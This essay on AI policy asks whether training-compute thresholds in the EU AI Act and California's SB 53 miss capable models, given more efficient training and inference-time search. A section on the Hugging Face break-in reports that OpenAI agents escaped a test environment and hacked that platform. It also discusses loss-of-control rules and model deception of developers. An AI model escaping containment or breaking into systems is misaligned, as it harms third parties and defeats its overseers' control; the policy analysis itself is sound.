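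Better algorithms complicate each review. They let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But they also let more developers build capable models, so lowering the threshold would bring many small companies under the rules. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that these improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years.

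A threshold that rises with the largest training runs moves away from the compute needed for any fixed level of ability even faster. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used for notable models had grown about fourfold a year. If the threshold rose at that pace while the compute needed for a given ability halved every nine months, the ratio between the two would grow about tenfold a year. This is acceptable if the aim is to learn what the newest models can do, but a serious weakness if it is to supervise every model with a particular dangerous ability.

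Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. In unclear cases, they count computation that either changes those parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on that move took about 10^11, so the search used about 540 times as many. All of the search counts because the moves were tailored to the program at that stage of its training. They would generally leave out computation used to produce material that could train any model. A machine-checked proof is useful to any model that can read it, so their criteria could exclude a long proof search that the Commission's rule on private synthetic data includes.

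Erben and colleagues would also have providers report two estimates of training compute, one from hardware and one from the model's design, and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). In the cases they examined, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4, so the mean was within a factor of 1.2 of each. Techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute would need no detailed tracking unless the regulator asked for it. That exemption is risky, because a small share of the compute can produce a large share of the ability. About 20% of DeepSeek-R1's training compute went to the stages after pre-training, and Erben and colleagues describe the resulting gain in reasoning as disproportionately large.

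The defenders quickly changed their position on these later stages. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and the highest share they knew of was 14%, apart from a small robotics model. A year later, Erben and colleagues wanted to count everything by default. They acknowledged that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, and that a year earlier they probably wouldn't have foreseen the shift towards later training.

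### What the argument implies for search

If the filter argument is right, regulators can largely leave search out of the compute count. A strong search usually needs a strong base model to write useful candidates and recognise promising ones. That model has probably already crossed the threshold, so the regulator will examine it anyway. That examination can include search, since Heim and Koessler want evaluators to use the available enhancements to bring out a model's full ability.

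This reasoning holds only if strong base models need large training runs and search with weaker models levels off before it matches them.

Erben and colleagues offer mixed evidence on whether large training runs are necessary. Reaching 80% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, once took a model with about 34 billion parameters. Specialised training on high-quality synthetic data later raised a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using only about 2% more compute than its original training. But these small models seemed to lack the flexibility to reason across fields. They conclude that later gains appear to depend on enough pre-training, which is plausible for general ability but less so for a single skill. The amount needed could also be below the legal threshold. The main training run of DeepSeek's V4-Pro fell just short of 10^25 operations, and with search the model got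 full marks on the Putnam.

The assumption that search levels off determines whether a safety margin can work. Let K be the training compute at which models become worrying without further help, and let G be the compute-equivalent gain from search and other enhancements, meaning the factor by which training compute would have to grow to have the same effect. To catch enhanced models, a regulator needs

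threshold ≤ K / G

Heim and Koessler cite estimates of up to 5 to 20 for G and suggest a margin of about ten for future improvements. If K is 10^26 and G is 20, the threshold should be no higher than 5 × 10^24. If search could raise G to 1,000, the threshold would have to fall to 10^23, the level the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The filter would then select almost everything, so the argument works only if G has a fairly low ceiling. Heim and Koessler expected such a ceiling because enhancements seemed unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling, but the estimates they cite date from 2023, before long reasoning became common.

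They also argue that a larger G would leave the order of models roughly the same if everyone can use the same enhancements and these work at least as well on bigger models. The company with the strongest model can run long searches too, and will probably be the first to reach a new ability that way. A filter aimed at the largest models would then give early warning, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that such warning gives society time to prepare defences before an ability spreads. The filter wouldn't ensure that anyone examines the smaller models that reach the same ability later.

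### False alarms

Suppose developers release 110 models, of which ten are dangerous. A compute threshold selects eight of the dangerous models and 50 harmless ones for capability tests. The tests catch seven of the eight and clear 45 of the 50, leaving five false alarms and three undetected dangerous models. Better tests could clear the other five harmless models and catch the dangerous one that the tests missed, but they couldn't catch the two that the threshold didn't select.

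A false alarm from a first filter costs roughly the price of a test, while a miss leaves a dangerous model unexamined. If a thorough evaluation costs $1 million and would prevent $10 billion in damage from a dangerous model, it is worth testing any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. These figures are invented, but any estimate with a similar gap between the cost of testing and the damage prevented favours a low threshold.

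Still, false alarms can do harm. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed American threshold of 10^25 could burden smaller developers and help better-funded rivals. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold. That comparison may exaggerate the gap. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that Anthropic has said most of its 2026 Claude models used no more than 10^26 operations, including later training. The same figure counts against the proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26, because the change would exclude most of those models.

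The burden of a false alarm also depends on which duties the law attaches to the threshold. Heim and Koessler recognised that the EU's duties to reduce risks and secure the model might go beyond what a filter should trigger, and hoped that codes of practice would adjust the safeguards to the test results. False alarms burden the regulator too. Erben and colleagues stress that its staff can evaluate only so many models thoroughly. If a low threshold sends them hundreds, they may test each one less carefully and miss a dangerous model that the filter correctly selected.

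### Misses

Moving the threshold reduces one error by increasing the other. The Institute for Law & AI considers it entirely plausible that a law will err in both directions at once, keeping obligations on large models that have proved harmless while missing smaller models that better algorithms, distillation and longer inference have made worth including. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the harmless models but also more of the dangerous ones, and lowering it would cover more of both. The filter therefore needs another way to include models below the threshold.

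The EU can designate smaller models directly, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out. Transformer considered other additions to a compute threshold after OpenAI released o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. A law could count the compute used for reinforcement learning or even inference. It could also cover any model whose abilities match those of models at the threshold, as versions of California's failed bill SB 1047 did. The essay calls this last option "a bit of a fudge", and it partly defeats the purpose of a filter, since someone has to test a model to know that its abilities match.

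Erben and colleagues propose an easier check, which is to compare a model's results with its reported compute and investigate any model that does unusually well for that compute. They intend this mainly to detect false reports, but it could also reveal an honestly reported model with unexpected abilities. For search, the outcome depends on how much effort the model is allowed, so V4-Pro could look ordinary when it answers directly and exceptional at its highest reasoning effort. The check also needs results to compare, and a company that searches privately with an unreleased model may not publish any.

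## The case that the training-compute line misses capable systems

Defenders of training-compute thresholds as a first filter accept that they will miss some systems, provided they still catch the most capable ones. Critics doubt that they will. Some think training compute was never a reliable guide to risk, while others think it used to work but is becoming less closely tied to what a system can do.

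### An unstable link between compute and risk

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the broadest case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. When the essay came out, no model in use had reached the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order, so the order relied on a prediction about models that didn't exist yet.

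Defenders of thresholds also say that abilities can appear unpredictably, which they treat as a reason to examine the largest models first. That follows only if the surprises come mostly from those models. If a better training method can produce a new ability at 10^24 FLOP, unpredictability is also a reason to examine smaller models.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, similarly warned soon after California's SB 53 became law that more efficient training could put more capable and riskier models below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. Its example concerned weak safeguards more than strong abilities. DeepSeek's latest models at the time were below the threshold, but US government tests found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A weaker model that complies with a criminal's requests may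 be more useful to them than a stronger one that refuses.

Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos make a narrower claim in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). Some techniques reduce the training compute a model needs while preserving or even increasing its abilities. If the legal definition of training compute does not cover these techniques, two equally capable models can have different legal status. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend policies that would close these gaps while keeping the thresholds. Hooker's objection would apply even to a perfectly drafted definition, because an exact count of operations can still be a poor guide to risk.

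### If search happens after training

The philosopher Toby Ord connected the problem to search in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). At the time, unnamed employees at leading AI companies were reporting that much larger pre-training runs had brought only modest gains, and OpenAI's o1 had shown that a model could do better on hard mathematics by reasoning for longer. Ord expected developers to put more of their compute into inference, and argued that the effect on regulation would depend on whether they used that inference to run finished models or to train new ones.

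For finished models, Ord offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then gives it 10,000 times its usual inference compute. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform about as well as one trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its training compute is a tenth of the European threshold, but it should perform like a model trained with more compute than the American threshold. The 0.7 comes from earlier estimates that ranged from 0.5 to 1, and even at 0.5 the model would match one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

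Larger pre-training runs raise the cost of the whole model, whereas a user can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on inference for one deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on everything else. Ord expects the largest gains on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming, and on work that takes people a long time. An amplified system could therefore far exceed the capability level the line is meant to catch on a few tasks and be ordinary on the rest.

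The compute needed for inference also limits the danger. If each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of the model. Someone who steals the weights has to pay for that compute too. For a law meant to prevent harm from millions of copies acting at once, such a system is less of a concern than an equally capable model that needs no search. But one compute-heavy search is enough to find a serious software vulnerability, which many people can then exploit with little compute.

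Ord's main caveat is that many methods of scaling inference plateau. Giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the compute might achieve little, because the model couldn't make good use of most of it. Ord thought developers were quickly increasing the amount of compute models could use before reaching the plateau, and cited a test in which OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

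Adding inference to the legal count would also conflict with the purpose of compute thresholds, which is to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", as Ord puts it. The same model could be below the line for one customer and above it for another.

### If search happens during training

If developers instead use the extra inference to generate training data, training runs start growing again, and a compute threshold can still capture much of the growth.

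Ord worries more about developers repeating the process, so that each new model generates the data for the next. AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program, worked this way. It began with a network that estimated good moves and the likely winner from a given position. A search procedure called this network thousands of times to look ahead, and found much better moves than the network chose alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the search would choose. The improved network made the next search stronger, and DeepMind repeated the cycle. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

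After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games against itself. With search, it had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without any search, the final network scored 3,055, about the level of a human professional, because its weights held much of what the searches had found during training.

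Go is a favourable case because it has exact rules and a clear winner. Ord says it is unclear whether the same cycle would work for language models, which might plateau early or need ever larger networks. If it did, each round could take much less time than the gap between major pre-training runs, and capabilities could rise quickly inside a company.

In this scenario, the law's main weakness is timing. Ord expected that the compute used would reach the European threshold, but believed the Act required oversight only once a company deployed the model. A company could then go through several rounds before outsiders learned how capable its systems had become. The Commission's later guidelines on internal use only partly close this gap. Ord proposes requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for increasing them, which a threshold alone doesn't do.

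### A test of both scenarios

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked Ord's argument against public test results. The essay came out of a fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. MIRI has a large stake in the answer because it has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. If developers could amplify small models without limit, those thresholds would fail too.

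Ruiloba Portilla collected results on four benchmarks covering graduate-level science, competition mathematics, expert questions in many fields and reasoning over long documents, grouped them by training compute and number of tokens generated, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. Scores rose with more tokens, but by shrinking amounts, and eventually levelled off. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. To reach 70% on the science benchmark, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300.

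Ruiloba Portilla concludes from this comparison that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute. But the two token counts differ by only a factor of 14. The increase in compute is probably smaller still, because a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and so uses less compute per token. If the larger model used three times as many parameters per token, the smaller one would need about five times as much inference compute.

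Even the figure of 1.4 agrees with Ord's, because a rate of 0.7 in one direction is about 1.4 in the other. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla disagree about how far inference can replace training. Ord's example replaces three orders of magnitude of training compute, while Ruiloba Portilla expects most models to plateau before that point. Ruiloba Portilla writes that the findings "slightly undermine" the example, but that regulators should still allow for gains from inference. Even one order of magnitude matters legally, because it is the difference between the European and Californian thresholds.

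The evidence for the plateau has weaknesses. Each curve joins the best results from different models, so it doesn't show where any one model would stop improving. No model can score above 100%, which flattens the curves near the top even if ability is still growing. Newer models tend to have more training compute and better algorithms, so some of the advantage attributed to compute may come from the algorithms.

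A comparison of two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, avoids this last problem because OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much training compute and scored higher on every benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from reasoning longer. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more from additional reasoning. The larger model's advantage generally grew with the difficulty of the benchmark. This supports the filter argument where it matters most, because it suggests that a small model can't solve the hardest tasks by reasoning longer. But each line in the comparison is based on only two settings for reasoning effort.

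The essay measures single runs of increasing length. It doesn't test repeated sampling and filtering, which poses the greatest challenge to the law and which Ruiloba Portilla names as a subject for further study. Even if lengthening one answer stops improving the score, a search like DeepSeek's, which kept the best of many candidate proofs, may keep improving. On most of the benchmarks, the plateau also moved over time as the number of tokens that gave the best score grew, although the gain per token showed no consistent trend.

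Ruiloba Portilla finds Ord's second scenario harder to dismiss, though the evidence is indirect. Developers are building models smaller than the optimal size for their training compute under the standard scaling law, and the ratio of actual to optimal size has been falling by about 42% a year. A smaller model takes more compute to train to a given level but less to run, which helps anyone who wants to generate large amounts of training data. The cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of AI ability has also fallen, by a median factor of 73 a year. That estimate is very uncertain, and averaging differently with one outlying score level removed gives 27. Lower generation costs make the cycle affordable, but public data can't show whether any company is running it.

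### Frontier models below 10^26

Carnegie noted in 2025 that, by outside estimates, only a few models had exceeded 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major developers to follow soon. But most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models stayed below that level, according to a disclosure Sam McCandlish made for the company in December. He said these included some that had advanced the frontier, and he credited better algorithms.

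This is the strongest evidence so far that a line at 10^26 misses capable models, because it concerns leading general-purpose models and comes from the company that trained them. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained another model above the line or intends to, but duties that apply to each new frontier model wouldn't cover the models below it.

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, so outsiders can't tell which ones were below the line or by how much. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would have narrowly missed the threshold, but the threshold would have to be ten times lower to catch one trained with 10^25. The statement also doesn't distinguish better training from better use of inference, since a model can set a record partly because it reasons for a long time during the test.

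The disclosure is also relevant to the reply to Ord. Ruiloba Portilla had to rely on outside estimates of training compute for most closed models. If those estimates were too high for Claude models, some of the performance attributed to training compute came from something else.

According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, legislators addressed opponents' concerns by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue cutoff for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation, so when efficient training brings frontier models below the threshold, California will need a new statute to respond.

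### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That threshold probably refers to the kind of harm that makes an incident reportable rather than to training compute, so the incident doesn't necessarily show that the compute line failed.

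SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model's break-in that injures nobody and falls short of catastrophe could easily meet none of these criteria, even if the model's training had used 10^28 operations.

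The compute line may also have excluded the incident. The reporting rule concerns frontier models, so at least one of the models involved would have to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. An unreleased research model played a leading role, and it is unclear from the state's explanation whether that model qualified.

California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends changes that would address either cause. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would expand incident reporting and set baseline standards for "all AI companies", with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Wider reporting would lower the level of harm at which incidents must be reported, and standards for every company would make the compute line less important. Because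 the report recommends both, we can't tell from it which part of SB 53 excluded the break-in.

OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the incident, though it had previously opposed the law, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho's outlet that Governor Newsom should not have vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill.

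The gap matters even if the compute line didn't cause it, because SB 53 exists largely to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to learn about risks before legislators decide on stricter rules, and says California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. When the law misses an incident, legislators lose evidence they could have used to correct the law.

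The November report also recommends letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This is close to Ord's second scenario, and the state could restrict the process itself without waiting for a model to cross a compute line. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement the recommendations.

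### A lower line for large developers

Anthropic has proposed covering large developers' models from 10^25 FLOP. This would bring the American threshold in line with Europe's and cover any of Anthropic's own 2026 models that used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish's statement gives only an upper limit, so the number of those models is unknown.

David Sacks's objection about smaller developers rests on the fixed costs of complying with safety rules. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1% of its revenue on it, while one with $10 million spends half. EconoTimes reports that Sacks earlier argued that smaller, focused models put useful pressure on the leading companies by being cheaper and faster. Rules that drove the developers of these smaller models out of the market would weaken that competition.

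The objection applies to a line based on compute alone, because a small company could cross it at Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations. The objection is much weaker against Anthropic's proposal if "large developers" excludes such companies, as SB 53's revenue cutoff does for its heavier duties. How much weaker depends on the definition of "large". A cutoff of $100 million in revenue would cover many more companies than one of $500 million, and a growing company might face the full cost as soon as it passed either.

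If small companies are exempt, however, one of them could train an efficient model above 10^25 FLOP, or run a long search with someone else's model, and have no duties in either case. Sacks may consider that acceptable. Anyone who wants the law to find every dangerous system can't accept it, because a company's size is a poor guide to what its best model can do with enough inference.

### Why lowering the line helps with only one of the failures

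Efficient training and search outside training can both leave a capable system below the line, but in different ways. Efficient training produces the same ability with fewer operations, and that ability is in the weights when training ends. A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold. At the nine-month halving rate that defenders of thresholds cite, a cut from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would last about two and a half years before the regulator had to lower it again.

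Search outside training changes what a system can do without changing its training compute. Suppose two companies use copies of the same model, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. One uses its copy to answer customers' questions directly. The other uses 10,000 times as much inference compute to search for vulnerabilities in a widely used program. A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers neither copy, and one with a threshold of 10^25 covers both, because any threshold on training compute must treat the two copies alike.

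Covering the model would still help if the regulator tested it with a realistic amount of search. But the threshold wouldn't determine how much search the test should include, and nothing would prompt a new test when a company later found a better way to search. A developer who trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could run the same search without being covered by the law.

Ord suggests a partial fix, with one threshold at 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models further trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would direct attention to the models that search can amplify most. Ord concedes that it would be more complicated and less clear-cut than a single line. The lower threshold has also become less selective since 2025, because most leading models now have that kind of training. And a company could still build a better search around one of these models without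 changing its training compute.

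## How much training compute can inference-time search replace?

A company that builds a better search around a small model is substituting inference compute for training compute. The rate of substitution determines how capable a system below the threshold can become. Most estimates since 2021 imply that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 10 to 100 times as much inference compute to do equally well on a task. Researchers agree less about how far the substitution can go. It works best when a program can check the answers and the smaller model occasionally gets them right.

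### How the searches work

In repeated sampling, the model attempts a problem many times. Its word choices are partly random, so the attempts differ. A verifier (a test, proof checker or scoring program that tells good candidates from bad ones) then selects an answer. The attempts are independent, so a developer can run them all at once.

Sequential reasoning uses the compute to work on a single answer. The model checks what it has written so far for mistakes and continues, either within one long answer or by revising a complete one. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a model to revise by showing it correct answers preceded by up to four wrong answers to the same question. Its answers kept improving beyond the fourth revision, but it also turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so the system had to choose among all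 the versions instead of taking the last.

Tree search scores partial solutions. In beam search, one variant, the model writes N possible first steps, and a second model trained to score individual steps rates them. The search keeps the best N/M, and the first model writes M continuations of each, which makes N candidates again. Snell and colleagues repeated this until the solutions were complete, for at most 40 rounds.

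Checking each step can greatly reduce the number of steps a model has to generate. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in 1,024 tries, so the model would generate about 10,000 steps for each correct proof. With a reliable checker for single steps, it could retry each step until it got it right and would need about 20 steps in total.

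Teams of agents combine these methods. Each agent reasons at length and uses tools, different agents try different approaches, and they share notes so that they can build on each other's partial results. Even a single attempt by one agent is a small search. In the software-repair runs analysed in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), an attempt took an average of 9.9 steps, such as searching the code, planning and editing.

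### Many tries and one verifier

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 1% of tries (p = 0.01), the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries (k = 100) succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 tries, the chance rises to about 95%. If the model succeeds on only 1 in 10,000 tries, it needs 10,000 tries to reach 63%.

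If a model has no chance of solving a problem in a single attempt (p = 0), increasing the number of attempts, k, doesn't help. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia, a family of eight models with up to 12 billion parameters, on a set of competitive programming problems. None of the eight solved any problem in 10,000 attempts per problem. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. No experiment can prove that p is exactly zero, and 10,000 failures are still compatible with a success rate of about 3 in 10,000, but the difference hardly matters to anyone paying for the search.

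The formula also gives only the chance that at least one answer is correct. With p = 0.01 and 100 tries, one answer is correct on average, and someone who picks at random still has a 1% chance of choosing a correct one. Taking the most common answer works only if the correct answer appears more often than any single wrong answer.

Brown and colleagues measured the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answer mathematics questions from the MATH benchmark. Raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when majority voting or a scoring model had to choose the answer, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, so the additional compute produced correct answers that the system mostly couldn't recognise.

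Verifier errors also limit how much search can help. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. If 1% of answers are correct, it accepts about five wrong answers for each correct one, so only about 17% of accepted answers are correct. Generating more answers doesn't change that share. Rarer solutions need stricter verifiers. If 1 in 10,000 answers is correct, and the verifier accepts just 1 in 10,000 wrong answers, about half the accepted answers are still wrong.

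Even the tests programmers rely on can be unreliable. SWE-bench Lite, a common benchmark, consists of 300 real faults in Python software, and a repair counts as correct if the project's own tests pass. *More Bang for the Buck* notes that for 34 of the 300, the tests don't always give the same result for the same repair.

### The first exchange rates

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training and inference compute in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks through self-play, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. On the 9 × 9 board, Jones varied the inference compute by having snapshots search between 1 and 512 positions before each move.

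Each tenfold increase in training compute made up for a roughly 15-fold cut in search. At that rate, going from the smallest search tree to the largest would be worth about a 200-fold increase in training compute. Jones was surprised that the two were so easy to exchange, and suggested the reason was that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. Hex is a favourable case, with exact rules and a definite winner, and the experiment was tiny. Its longest runs used about 10^17 operations, a hundred-millionth of the European threshold.

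*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, extended the comparison to other techniques. It estimated that with repeated sampling and filtering, a tenfold cut in training compute requires about 30 times as much inference compute (1.5 orders of magnitude). Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes the survey's rule of thumb that each technique can save around one order of magnitude of compute, with large differences between techniques and domains.

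Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that combining techniques allows trades of two to three orders of magnitude between training and inference compute. The upper end would match the 1,000-fold gain at which a first filter stops being selective. But some of the techniques aren't searches. One is to train a smaller model on more data, which uses more training compute to reduce inference compute. A training-compute count therefore misses less of the gain than the combined figure suggests.

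### A small model against one 14 times larger

The best-known test on language models is the one by Snell and colleagues. They used a version of PaLM 2, a Google model, and 500 questions from MATH, which collects problems from high-school competitions. Its opponent was a model with about 14 times as many parameters, trained on the same amount of data, that answered each question once. Snell and colleagues gave both sides the same total compute, adding training and inference together. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can then multiply its inference compute by

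M + 3(M − 1) / R

where R is the number of tokens the model generates in use divided by the number it was trained on. The 3 appears because training takes three times as much compute per token as inference. With M = 14 and R = 0.16, the smaller model can use about 258 times its normal inference compute. With R = 22, as for a popular service, the factor is only about 16, because the saving from the cheaper training run has to pay for far more answers.

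On easy and medium questions, the smaller model with search generally did better when R was low. On hard questions, or with R = 22, the larger model usually did better. No search method made much progress on the hardest fifth of questions. Snell and colleagues defined difficulty by how often the smaller model succeeded on a single try, so p was close to zero for these questions.

When R is 0.16, the smaller model's 258 answers take about 18 times as much compute as one answer from the larger model. On the easier questions, this extra inference compute was enough to offset a 14-fold cut in training compute.

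Accounts of this result often leave out its conditions. *The Inference Gap*, a conference poster on AI governance by Caparelli Piochi, cites it as evidence that evaluations at a fixed inference budget miss what models can do, but doesn't mention the hard questions. The point about evaluations still holds, but a regulator worried about new abilities cares most about problems that models can't yet solve, and the smaller model did worst on those.

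The experiment also favored search in other ways. The researchers fine-tuned their models to revise and check solutions. They also sorted the questions by difficulty using 2,048 attempts at each one, eight times the largest budget in their comparison of search methods, and left that compute out of the totals. Even so, more search sometimes made results worse. On easy questions, beam search with a large budget found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Some consisted of repetitive filler, and others stopped after a step or two.

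The experiment didn't explore a case that matters for the law. A company that wants to solve one problem generates very few tokens compared with the number used in training, so R is close to zero and the formula permits almost unlimited search. The limit for such a company is the point at which more search no longer helps.

### Ten thousand attempts

Brown and colleagues sampled more attempts per problem than anyone before them on most of these tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues in one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The best system at the time, which used stronger models, solved 43% in one attempt. Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000.

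Pythia-160M, a very small model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Lucky guesses probably contributed, because an attempt counted if its final answer was correct, and many of the answers are short numbers. Gains are easier to trust on tasks that require a formal proof or a working program, which are much harder to guess.

Brown and colleagues also compared Llama-3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters at equal inference compute. The smaller model made more attempts and solved more problems on three of the four benchmarks, including one where the Lean proof checker verified every proof. If both models trained on the same amount of data, the smaller one took about a ninth of the training compute and needed no additional inference compute. This is the most favourable trade-off between training and inference compute in any of the studies. On competitive programming, however, the 70-billion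 model almost always solved more problems for the same inference compute, so how much training compute a regulator should expect search to replace depends on the task.

Comparing prices gives a similar result. With five attempts per fault, the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. With one attempt per fault, GPT-4o solved 24% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The prices are from 2024 and include the companies' margins, so they are only a rough measure of compute.

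### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The later studies start from a weakness in the earlier ones, which took existing models and searched with them. A developer who plans to search can train a different model from the start. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, looked for the best combination of model size N, training tokens D and number of tries k. They fitted their formulas to 106 small models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters. One formula predicts a loss, here a measure of how often all k tries fail:

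loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. For any given training budget, the best choice was a much smaller model, trained on much more data and sampled many times.

Two models with identical training compute can benefit very differently from search. In one comparison, every model used 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP in training and had the same inference budget, which allowed 27 tries per question for a model with 37 million parameters but only one for a model with 901 million. The small model solved 57.9% of a set of simple reasoning questions and the large one 18.4%. The small models kept an advantage after fine-tuning, though it shrank on some tasks.

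The formula also limits how much training compute sampling can replace. Increasing k from one to infinity lowers the loss by at most G, so if a developer cuts N and D so far that the terms containing them grow by more than G, no number of tries can make up for it. This limit exists because the formula adds its four terms together, which is an assumption about how sampling and training interact. The scaling law for pass@k in which every constant depends on k makes no such assumption. We can't tell from the data which of the two holds at the scale of the legal thresholds, because the largest training runs behind Roberts and colleagues' formula used about 390,000 times less compute than the European threshold.

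Other studies have headline results that seem to contradict one another. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that a model with 1 billion parameters and a well-chosen search outperformed one with 405 billion on 500 MATH questions. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary ones and found that making the model bigger was usually more efficient. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model reached about the same accuracy as a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model while using a fifth of the training compute. On open-ended mathematics, its training-compute advantage over a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was only a factor of 1.6.

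*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* and *Scale or Reason?* can both be right because they measure different things. The 405-fold difference in the first paper is in parameters, not training compute, and it leaves out the compute used to train the model that scores the candidates. The paper reports that the best search method depends heavily on that scoring model and on the difficulty of the problem. *Scale or Reason?* lets each model write one long answer and uses no verifier, so it tests the kind of search that benefits least from checkable tasks.

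*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives the same two conditions mathematically. It analyses a simplified model of learning in which a system draws several candidates and a reward model picks one. In this setting, drawing more candidates helps more than adding training data if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

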